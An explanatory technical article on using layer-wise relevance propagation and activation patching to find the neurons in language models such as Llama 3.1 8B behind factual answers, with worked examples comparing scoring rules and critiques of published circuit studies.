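# Relevance propagation for finding the neurons behind a language model's factual answers

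## What is a neuron circuit, and why look for one behind a factual answer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. One of its standard test cases is factual recall, in which a language model answers a question using information stored in its weights during training. For example, a capable model answers "Austin" when asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so unless the model has learned a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, it has to compute the state from the city and then the capital from the state. Researchers want to find which parts of the model produced the answer.

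A neuron circuit is a small set of neurons, with the connections between them, that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and identified 257 of its 458,752 neurons. They used relevance propagation, which takes the score the model gives to its answer and passes it back through the network so that every neuron receives a share. Whether such a list explains anything depends on what a neuron is and how one would check the list.

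### Tokens, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector of a few thousand numbers, and that vector starts off the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running total. In every layer an attention block and then an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a feed-forward block) compute something from the stream and add the result back in:

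new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then converts the logits to probabilities, and "Austin" gets the highest probability because its logit is the largest.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. The MLP block works on each position separately. Each attention block contains several heads. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and adds in a weighted mix of information from them. Whatever the model computes at the token "Dallas" can therefore reach the end of the question only through attention.

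In Llama and Qwen models the MLP block is gated. It multiplies its input x by two matrices, G (the gate) and U. It puts the first result through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squashes large negative ones to almost zero. It then multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and a third matrix, the down-projection D, brings the product back to the width of the residual stream:

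h = SiLU(Gx) × Ux, and MLP output = Dh

A neuron is one entry of h. If the gate matrix gives 2 for some neuron and the other matrix gives 3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the neuron's activation is about 5.3. If the gate matrix gave −4 instead, the activation would be about −0.2, and the neuron would be nearly inactive. Each neuron corresponds to one column of D, which is a fixed direction in the residual stream. The neuron adds that column, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. The output of an MLP block is the sum of what its neurons add.

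Some earlier work instead used the coordinates of the block's output, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues prefer h because SiLU and the multiplication act on each entry of h separately. This encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single entries during training, which researchers call a privileged basis. Nothing comparable favors the coordinates of the output.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that models of two to four billion parameters have between 229,376 neurons (Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers of 8,192) and 350,208 (Qwen3 4B). The same models have only 234 to 1,188 components if we count attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead. A neuron circuit usually treats the same neuron at two token positions as two different nodes, since its activation at "Dallas" may play a different role from its activation at the end of the question. For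 a question of twenty tokens, Llama 3.2 3B therefore has about 4.6 million nodes.

### What earlier work found about factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the reason to expect a fact to pass through MLP neurons. It studied the older models GPT-2 and GPT-J on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". According to the paper, early MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") travels to the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the one attribute the prompt asks for.

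The evidence for enrichment came from a deletion experiment by Geva and colleagues. They translated the stream at the last subject token into vocabulary items, took the top 50, and measured what share also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at that position cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. For extraction, they checked whether the token that a block promoted most strongly at the final position was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this was true of at least one attention block on 68.2% of prompts, and of at least one MLP block on 31.3%. Both measurements treat a vector from the middle of the network as if it were an output, an approximation that is worse in early layers. The gap between 88% and 30% is wide enough that this probably does not matter much.

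Later work has kept the broad picture but complicated nearly every part of it, including extraction, which combines several mechanisms. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in the model Pythia-2.8b. Some heads add facts about the Colosseum whether or not they answer the prompt. Others add the names of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A mixed group does both, and MLP blocks also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because these contributions overlap on it, although several of them would produce the wrong answer on their own.

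MLP blocks also contribute in later layers, at the final position, and not only early on, at the subject. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) reports that, for "the capital of France is", heads in GPT-2 small carry "France" to the final position, where a late MLP block shifts the residual stream towards "Paris". *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines facts that change over time, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in a given year. It reports that four models of about eight billion parameters have two routes to the answer and use both for most questions. In one, the year alters the representation of the subject, much as the older account would suggest. In the other, information about the year reaches the final position directly,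 and upper-layer MLP blocks turn it into a preference for the right club.

The pattern also depends on the model's design. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) reproduced the early-MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLP blocks. This effect appeared only when they deleted the attention layers' output outright. Another way of cutting off those layers changed little.

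Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly, giving the remaining layers activations from a prompt about a different person. Counting the initial embedding, the set had about six members on average in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen, 78.6% of these sets skip a layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better. Redundancy is clear in both models. When the search could continue into deeper layers, it found a different working set for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. It remains unclear whether the models use these alternative sets when their activations are left unaltered.

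So a single layer is the wrong place to look for a fact. A list of six layers would not narrow the search much either, since each holds thousands of neurons and most of them presumably have nothing to do with the fact. This is a reason to search at the level of neurons, but not to expect one neuron per fact, as the older search for "knowledge neurons" sometimes encouraged people to do. The Dallas question is also harder than anything in the experiments above, because it needs two lookups and the three-step account includes only one. However the lookups happen, a circuit made up only of MLP neurons is incomplete, because it treats attention heads as connections between neurons when some of the recall happens in the heads themselves.

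### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

More formally, a circuit is a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are parts of the model, here neurons at particular token positions, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that it influences. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a neuron in layer 3 can directly influence one in layer 20, and the number of possible edges is enormous. The definition requires sparsity because the whole model is trivially responsible for everything it does.

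Saying that part of a network is responsible for an answer is a causal claim, so researchers test it by intervening. In ablation, they remove the part's contribution and measure how the output changes. The crudest version sets a neuron's activation to zero. But the neuron may rarely take that value, and the rest of the network may then respond to the unusual value rather than to the missing information. Many researchers therefore set the activation to its average over a collection of prompts.

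Activation patching replaces a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt. For example, we can run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question with "Chicago", where the answer is "Springfield". We then rerun the Dallas question with one neuron's activation copied from the Chicago run, let every later layer recompute, and measure how far the logit of "Austin" falls relative to that of "Springfield". If it falls a lot, the neuron carried information that distinguishes the two questions.

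What the test can find depends on the second prompt. A neuron that pushes the output towards capital cities in general should have much the same activation in both runs, so copying it across changes nothing and the neuron looks irrelevant. Chughtai and colleagues criticise a well-known earlier circuit study for this reason, because it explained how a model chooses between two names but not how it comes to output a name at all. A comparison with "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" would reveal the capital neurons but miss the Texas ones.

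Testing neurons one at a time can also miss redundant ones. If two neurons can each do a job alone, patching only one has no effect, so a researcher will discard both. A circuit therefore needs to be tested as a set as well as neuron by neuron.

### Why not patch every neuron?

The obvious procedure is to patch each neuron in turn and keep those with the largest effects, but every patch needs its own forward pass, a complete run of the model from input to output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs for that one prompt.

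In smaller models, the procedure is possible but still very slow. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed it on factual prompts in Gemma 2 9B. Patching all 14,336 neurons of one layer took 53.43 seconds. The model has 42 layers, so a full sweep would take about 37 minutes per prompt at that rate. Patching each neuron separately at each position of a twenty-token question would take roughly twelve and a half hours, and fifty such questions would take about 26 days.

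Attribution patching, which estimates the same effects from gradients, took 0.28 seconds for the layer. The gradient of the answer's score with respect to a neuron's activation measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts estimates the effect of patching. One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, computes the gradients for every neuron. The whole estimate therefore requires two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are.

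This is still an estimate, because it assumes that the score changes linearly with the neuron's activation, and often it does not. Suppose the score rises one for one with an activation above 1 and is flat below that. If the patch would lower the activation from 3 to 0, the gradient predicts a fall of 3, but the true fall is 2. If the patch would raise the activation from 0 to 3, the gradient is zero and predicts no change, but the score rises by 2. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in real models comes from such nonlinearities later in the network, which inspecting the neuron itself does not reveal. On the factual prompts in Gemma, the errors summed to only 1.8% of the summed true effects. But errors can be concentrated in a few components. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for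 80% of them.

Attribution and intervention provide different kinds of evidence. Attribution estimates each neuron's share of an output from unmodified runs. Intervention means changing the neuron and observing the result. A high attribution score is a reason to test a neuron but does not by itself show that the neuron matters. Kramár and colleagues combine the two by ranking all nodes with an attribution estimate, which takes little compute, and then patching them one by one from the top. This catches neurons that the estimate overrates. It helps much less with neurons that the estimate wrongly puts near zero, because the patching stops long before it reaches them, so they also propose patching random batches of the remaining nodes to bound what the ranking may have missed.

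The quality of the shortlist therefore depends heavily on the quality of the one-pass estimate. Relevance propagation is an alternative to the plain gradient for making this estimate. It also needs just one backward pass, but it uses rules designed to keep the total constant as they pass the answer's score down from layer to layer.

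## How does relevance propagation pass an answer's score back through a transformer?

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find which pixels led an image classifier to its decision. LRP divides the classifier's score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. A pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For example, they traced a digit-recognition network's score for "6" when the image was a handwritten 2. The lower part of the 2 had positive relevance, and the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, had strongly negative relevance.

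*What is relevant in a text document?* applied the same procedure to text classifiers, with words in place of pixels. In both cases the researchers were interested in the inputs. But the procedure must give every intermediate unit a share of the score before it reaches the inputs, and a search for neuron circuits needs those intermediate shares.

### How a unit divides its relevance

Suppose unit j multiplies each of its inputs aᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ and adds up the results. Input i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to the sum, and it receives the same fraction of the unit's relevance Rⱼ:

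relevance passed from j to i = Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ

If three inputs contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, the contributions sum to 4, and the unit passes down 6, 4 and −2. An input that feeds several units adds up the relevance it receives from each.

The fractions always sum to one, so the total relevance is the same at every layer, a property called conservation. If the logit of "Austin" is 20, the relevance in each layer sums to 20, and a unit with a relevance of 2 accounts for a tenth of the logit whether it is in layer 5 or layer 25.

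Conservation alone is a weak requirement, however. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but every input appears to support the decision, even those that counted against it. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP by a set of constraints instead of a single formula. Many rules satisfy these constraints, and a unit's relevance depends on which rule the researcher picks.

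The basic rule also produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9, the sum is 0.1, and a unit with a relevance of 1 passes down 50 and −49. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares become 25 and −24.5. They sum to 0.5, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. In practice, ε is tiny and absorbs almost nothing, except where contributions nearly cancel. A bias, which is a constant that a layer adds to its sum, absorbs relevance in the same way, because no input is responsible for it.

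In deep networks, large positive and negative shares can accumulate and nearly cancel, which makes individual scores erratic. The gamma rule reduces this noise by giving extra weight to the positive contributions when a unit's sum is positive. For contributions of 5 and −4 and a relevance of 1, the basic rule passes down 5 and −4, while the gamma rule with γ = 1 passes down 1.67 and −0.67. As γ grows, the shares approach 1 and 0. For any γ, the shares still add up to the unit's relevance, but the researcher has to choose γ.

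In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) found that the gamma rule helped a great deal in image transformers. They did not see as much noise in language models and used the epsilon rule there. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used the basic rule.

### The replacement model

Nobody has to program these divisions one by one. Write zⱼ for unit j's sum, and define its coefficient cⱼ as its relevance divided by that sum, Rⱼ/zⱼ. The basic rule then gives input i a total relevance of

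Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ

The relevance of an input is its activation times a coefficient, and the coefficient is a weighted sum of the coefficients above it. Gradients follow the same formula when they pass back through a linear layer. In a network with only linear layers, LRP with the basic rule would therefore multiply each activation by its gradient. The match with gradients also holds when a block adds its output to the residual stream, because the old stream and the new output both get the coefficient of the sum.

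A transformer isn't linear, but researchers can make its backward pass behave almost as if it were. They build a replacement model with the same forward pass as the original, so it produces the same activations and logits. In the backward pass, the software treats certain nonlinear parts as constants, fixed at the values they had on the current prompt. The replacement model's gradients are the coefficients that LRP needs, and one backward pass computes them for every neuron. Because the constants depend on the prompt, each prompt in effect has its own replacement model.

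Relevance is conserved across the residual stream as a whole. Between any two blocks, it sums to the logit over all the stream's coordinates and token positions. The relevance of one layer's neurons doesn't add up to the logit, because they receive only the share assigned to their MLP block's output, while the rest passes directly along the residual stream. Adding the relevance of neurons from different layers doesn't recover the logit either. If a neuron in layer 3 acts through one in layer 20, the same relevance passes through both and is counted twice.

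Arora and colleagues freeze three things in the replacement model. Each of them would otherwise break conservation, though for a different reason.

Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the stream by its root mean square, a measure of how large its entries are. Doubling every entry therefore leaves the result practically unchanged. When scaling the input doesn't change the output, gradient times input sums to zero, so nearly all the relevance that reaches this step vanishes. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for common settings, citing earlier work by Ali and colleagues. If the software treats the divisor as a constant, the step becomes a plain rescaling and relevance passes through it unchanged. However, the method then ignores that a neuron that enlarges the stream weakens everything else the next block reads.

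The activation function SiLU multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z), a number between 0 and 1. The replacement model freezes σ(z), so all the output's relevance goes to z. This replaces the slope of the curve at z with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the curve at z. The two slopes can differ a lot. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient assigns z no relevance even though the output is not zero. The frozen multiplier is about 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 ≈ −0.28, which is the full output.

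**Attention weights.** An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each position from that position's part of the residual stream. The head scores each position it can read from by multiplying that position's key with the reading position's query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. Suppose the last position of the Dallas question reads from only two tokens, "Dallas" with a score of 2.2 and "capital" with a score of 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. If the value at "Dallas" would add 4 points to the "Austin" logit at full weight and the value at "capital" would add nothing, the head adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points.

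The residual stream enters this calculation through the values and again through the weights, so gradient times input counts too much. Scaling the stream by α scales the values by α and the scores by α², since a score is a product of two things that both depend on the stream. Working through the derivative gives

gradient × input = output + 2 × Σₖ Aₖ(sₖ − s̄)vₖ

where Aₖ is the weight on token k, sₖ its score, vₖ its value, and s̄ the weighted average score. In the example the extra term is about 1.6, and the total is 5.2 instead of 3.6. The extra term is twice the covariance between scores and values, so it is large when the tokens with high scores also have large values. That is presumably common in a head that does something useful. Freezing the weights removes the extra term, and the value at "Dallas" receives the whole 3.6.

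### The half rule

One nonlinear operation remains. A gated MLP block multiplies two quantities that both depend on its input, and freezing the SiLU multiplier doesn't change that. With the multiplier fixed at s, the block computes

m(x) = D(s × Gx × Ux)

where G, U and D are the gate, up and down matrices. Multiply the input by any number α. Gx and Ux both grow by the factor α while s and D stay fixed, so m(αx) = α²m(x). In mathematical terms, the function is homogeneous of degree 2. Now differentiate both sides with respect to α and set α = 1. The chain rule gives

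Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂m/∂xᵢ = 2m(x)

Gradient times input therefore adds up to exactly twice the output. This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, and Arora and colleagues use it to justify the half rule, which halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product. Without the rule, relevance doubles each time a path passes through a gated block. A path through ten of them would count 1,024 times, and neurons in early layers would look far too important.

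For example, suppose a block has two inputs, 2 and 1, and a single neuron with gate weights (1, 0), up weights (1, 1) and output weight 0.5. The gate side gives 2 and the up side gives 3, as in the earlier example of a gated neuron, so the activation is again 5.28 and the output is 2.64.

The relevance at the output is 2.64, all of which belongs to the one neuron. The half rule sends 1.32 to the gate side and 1.32 to the up side. Only the first input affects the gate side, so it receives all of that 1.32. On the up side, the inputs contribute 2 and 1 to a sum of 3, so the first receives 0.88 and the second 0.44. The first input therefore receives 2.20 and the second 0.44, which add up to the original 2.64.

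| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule | 2.20 | 0.44 | 2.64 |
| Multiplier frozen, no halving | 4.40 | 0.88 | 5.28 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 5.03 | 0.88 | 5.91 |
| Whole gate side frozen | 1.76 | 0.88 | 2.64 |

The last row restores conservation differently, by treating SiLU(Gx) as a constant and giving all the credit to the up side. Both methods conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer either one. Achtibat and colleagues compared them in Llama 2 7B by deleting input tokens from the prompt. If relevance scores are good, deleting the most relevant tokens first should lower the model's output quickly, and deleting the least relevant first should lower it slowly. On Wikipedia text, the gap between the two output curves was 9.49 with the gate side treated as a constant and 10.93 with the half rule's equal split. The larger gap supports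 the half rule, although the test concerns input tokens and not neurons.

A theoretical argument also supports the equal split. In the example, removing the second input lowers the output by 0.88 if the first input is still present, but changes nothing if the first is already gone, because the gate is then shut. The average of 0.88 and 0 is 0.44, which is the half rule's share. The same calculation for the first input averages 2.64 and 1.76 to give 2.20. This average over orders of removal is the Shapley value from game theory, and Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split of a product from it. Relevance and ablation therefore measure different things. Ablating the second input alone lowers the output by 0.88, twice that input's relevance.

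The halving affects only what a neuron passes down to its inputs, and the neuron's own relevance is its activation times the coefficient from above. Older models such as GPT-2 have no gates and don't need the rule, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied it only to the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models in their experiments.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Freezing the attention weights means that no relevance ever reaches the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues regard this as a serious gap, and AttnLRP is their attempt to close it. It first splits each product in the attention head equally, just as the half rule does in the MLP block. In the Dallas example, 1.8 of the head's 3.6 goes to the value at "Dallas" and 1.8 to its attention weight. To get from the weights back to the scores, AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its best linear approximation at the current scores:

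relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − Aᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the score, Aᵢ is the resulting weight, and Rᵢ is the relevance assigned to that weight. The score of 2.2 for "Dallas" receives relevance of 2.2 × (1.8 − 0.9 × 1.8), or about 0.4. The method divides this equally between the query and the key. The subtraction reflects competition between tokens. If "capital" had a positive score, it would receive negative relevance for drawing weight away from "Dallas".

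The other 1.4 goes to the constant term of the approximation. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when every score is zero. Part of each weight therefore doesn't come from the scores, and the scores shouldn't receive relevance for it. Two earlier versions of LRP enforced strict conservation here, so they could assign relevance to a score close to zero and then divide by that score in the next step back. On a question about Mount Everest in Llama 2 7B, these versions produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and the frozen-weight method stayed between −4 and 4.

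AttnLRP can also find neurons. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small model Phi-1.5 a prompt about where the ice bear lives, which it completed with "Arctic", and ranked the MLP neurons by relevance. One neuron in layer 17 stood out, and the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold temperatures. They then switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store. This is weak evidence about the first neuron, because they changed two neurons at once and the amplified one may have caused most of the change in the answer.

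Three implementations therefore agree on nearly everything except attention:

| Operation | Arora and colleagues | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Achtibat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers | Basic rule | Basic rule | Epsilon rule |
| Normalisation | Divisor frozen | Divisor frozen | Same effect as freezing |
| Activation function | Multiplier frozen | Multiplier frozen | Same effect as freezing |
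| Product in a gated MLP | Half to each side | Half to each side | Half to each side |
| Attention weights | Frozen | Ordinary gradient | Softmax rule above |

The first two are both called RelP, short for relevance patching, and score a neuron by multiplying its activation, or the change in its activation between two prompts, by its coefficient. They treat attention differently, which is easy to overlook.

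Relevance can also get lost through positional encodings, the part of a transformer that represents word order. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's embedding at the start. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that counting only the token's share of the relevance then violates conservation, because some of the relevance belongs to the position vector. Llama and Qwen models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, the paper extends AttnLRP so that the rotations receive relevance in every layer. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3 8B, this improved one measure of how well the scores rank input tokens from 0.365 to 0.377, and on next-word prediction only from 0.559 to 0.562.

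The first of these losses hardly matters for a neuron circuit, because it happens at the bottom of the network, after every neuron has received its score. The second matters more, but only as part of a larger problem. A method that freezes the attention weights ignores everything that determines which positions a head attends to, and this includes rotations, since they act only on queries and keys.

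### Neurons that direct attention

The main objection to freezing the attention weights is that a neuron receives no relevance for its effect on those weights. In the earlier example, a head adds 3.6 to the logit of "Austin". Suppose "Dallas" has its score of 2.2 only because a certain neuron, active at the last position, makes the query there match "Dallas". Without the neuron, both scores would be 0, both weights would be 0.5, and the head would add only 2.0. The neuron therefore adds 1.6 to the logit but receives no relevance through this head. Checking conservation would not reveal this omission, because the full 3.6 is still passed back, all of it to whatever produced the value at "Dallas".

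Factual questions may well depend on such neurons. The words "capital of" have to affect which information the last position collects, and they can do so through its queries. A neuron that recognises a request for a capital could then matter a great deal but still score low, because it would receive relevance only for its other effects, such as directly raising the logits of capital cities.

How much relevance methods lose by freezing attention weights seems to depend on the model. Achtibat and colleagues took a version with frozen weights and replaced only its attention rules with their own. In the token-deletion test on Llama 2 7B, the gap between the curves grew from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. In a standard image transformer, their full method scored 6.19 and the frozen version 6.06, so small a difference that they recommend skipping the softmax in such models when speed matters.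 The language-model result is more relevant here, and it supports the objection to freezing. But a token can receive credit along many routes, so the figures don't measure how many individual neurons a frozen model would miss.

Arora and colleagues reply, reasonably, that they use the replacement model only to choose neurons. They test the resulting circuit in the original model, where the attention weights can change. If the circuit lacked neurons that direct attention, ablating everything outside it should disrupt the attention heads and lower the circuit's faithfulness, the fraction of the model's behaviour that it preserves. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's behaviour.

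That reply is weaker than it looks, because the test replaces each ablated neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, and the agreement sentences all follow a few fixed templates. A neuron that directs an attention head to the subject of every sentence probably has much the same activation each time, so its average works almost as well as its actual value. The circuit can then pass the test without containing that neuron. Questions that all have the form "What is the capital of the state containing …?" would cause the same problem. Using prompts with more varied wording, or setting ablated activations to zero, would make the test harder.

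Another possible response is to leave the attention weights unfrozen, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did. Ordinary gradients then flow into the queries and keys, and neurons that direct attention receive some credit. Conservation fails, as the covariance term showed, but that may be tolerable for ranking neurons. The greater difficulty is that softmax flattens out as a head concentrates on one token, so a neuron gets less credit the more firmly it directs the head. In the example, the gradient-based estimate of the "Dallas" score's effect is about 0.8, half of the true effect of 1.6. If the score were 5 instead of 2.2, the head would put over 99% of its weight on "Dallas". Resetting the score to 0 would then lower the logit by about 2.0, but the gradient-based estimate would be only 0.13.

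AttnLRP uses the same derivative of the softmax and halves the result, so it has this problem too. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that their method's improvement over ordinary gradients was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They suggest that attention needs more carefully chosen rules.

Arora and colleagues used the version with frozen weights to find the 257 neurons for the Dallas question. These neurons are candidates for the ones that supplied "Texas" and "Austin". This version would miss a neuron whose only role was to make the last position read from "Dallas", however important that neuron was.

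## How does each neuron, and each connection, get its score?

To score the neurons behind an answer, a researcher first runs the prompt and saves every neuron's activation at every token position. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues started the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token should be the capital. The researcher then chooses an output quantity, such as the logit of "Austin", and runs one backward pass from it through the replacement model. The gradient for each neuron at each position is its coefficient, and the neuron's score there is its activation times this coefficient.

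The documentation page *Latent Feature Attribution*, from LXT, a library that implements AttnLRP, gives a short code example with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The prompt ends "My cats love to play with my", and the model's top prediction is "dogs". The program attaches a small function, called a hook, to each layer to save the relevance as it passes backward through the model. It then sums the relevance at each token to get one number per token and layer. To score neurons, one would attach the hooks to the hidden layer of each MLP block and skip the sum.

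### With and without a second prompt

There are two versions of the RelP score. The unpaired version needs only the prompt itself:

unpaired score = v(x) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on prompt x, m is the output quantity, and ∂m/∂v is the coefficient. The paired version also uses a second prompt x′ and replaces the activation with the change in activation:

paired score = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

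Suppose only three neurons matter for the Dallas question. One responds to Texas, another to requests for a capital, and the third raises the logit of "Austin". The second prompt is the same question about Chicago, and the output quantity is the logit of "Austin". All the numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Activation, Dallas | Activation, Chicago | Coefficient | Unpaired score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
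| Texas | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Capital | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Austin | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

As in activation patching, a neuron that is equally active in both runs gets a score of zero, so the capital neuron has a paired score of zero even though its unpaired score is the highest. Paired scores help explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Springfield". Unpaired scores also credit neurons that the model would use for any question about a capital, and some that it would use for any prompt. Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many token positions. Paired scoring would have given these neurons low scores automatically if their activations barely changed between the two prompts.

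The choice of second prompt matters, especially for factual questions. Li and Subramani used paired scores on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and made each second prompt by reordering the answer options so that a different letter was correct. Both prompts involve the same scientific fact, so neurons that supply it may have similar activations in both and score low, while neurons that track the position of the right option score high. A second prompt about a different fact would be better for finding the neurons that supply the knowledge.

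Papers also compare the two prompts in different directions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the original activation from the one on the second prompt, so a neuron that supports the answer gets a negative score. Li and Subramani take the coefficient from the second prompt instead of the first. Their score estimates what the Dallas activation would add to the Chicago run, whereas the formula above estimates what the Dallas run would lose without that activation.

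In practice, the two versions sometimes agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compared them on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", not "are". The two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of their top 1,024.

However, this is probably weak evidence about factual questions, because the agreement task is symmetric. Suppose a neuron has activation a on singular sentences and b on plural ones, and its coefficient for "is" minus "are" is g. Its unpaired score is ag on singular sentences. On plural sentences "are" is correct, so the output quantity changes sign and the score is −bg. If half the sentences are singular, the average is (a − b)g/2, which is half the paired score of (a − b)g, so the two rankings match. Questions about capitals lack this symmetry. The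 capital neuron promotes the correct answer every time, so its unpaired score doesn't cancel in the average.

### Choosing the output quantity

The simplest choice is the logit of one answer, as in the table. Another is the difference between two logits, such as "Austin" minus "Springfield". Suppose half of the capital neuron's effect on "Austin" is a general push towards capitals, which raises "Springfield" just as much. That half cancels in the difference, so the neuron's unpaired score falls from 6 to 3. The other half remains because it comes from activating the Austin neuron. A logit difference therefore has some of the same effect as a second prompt, even when the scores are unpaired.

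Li and Subramani used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. This equals the answer's logit minus a term that depends on all the logits, and differentiating it gives

coefficient = (1 − p) × (effect on the answer's logit − average effect on the other logits)

where p is the answer's probability and the average gives likelier tokens more weight. A neuron that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero, which is sensible. The factor 1 − p is more awkward. In Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a later paper that automates the labelling of circuits, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. At that probability, 1 − p is only 0.035. This doesn't affect the ranking within one prompt, but in an average over many prompts, the ones the model is least sure about would dominate. A difference between two log-probabilities on the same prompt doesn't have this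 problem, because the extra term cancels and leaves the plain logit difference.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five largest logits. This works on any prompt because the researcher doesn't need to know the right answer or pick a rival answer for comparison. But the five most likely tokens for this question appear to be "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas", and the sum weights them equally. A neuron that adds one to the logit for "The" therefore gets as much credit as one that adds one to the logit for "Austin". A neuron that adds three to the logit for "Austin" and subtracts three from the logit for "Texas" gets a score of zero, even though it may determine whether the model names the capital or the state.

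In the ADAG paper, Arora and colleagues also compute each neuron's contribution to each of the five logits separately, which shows how a neuron in the circuit affects each possible answer. A neuron whose effects cancelled is still left out, because it never entered the circuit. The logit of "Austin" or a logit difference seems a better choice for the narrower question of why the model answered "Austin".

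### Negative scores, sums and averages

A neuron's unpaired score is negative when its activation and coefficient have opposite signs, which means the neuron lowers the output quantity. The sign of the activation alone doesn't determine the sign of the score. In a gated MLP block, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative, for example when the gate matrix gives 2 and the other matrix gives −3, but its score is positive if its coefficient is also negative.

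Interventions can check the sign of a score. The ADAG paper identifies a cluster of neurons that suppresses the capitals of southern states. When Arora and colleagues set these neurons to zero on the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%. The odds more than doubled, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1.

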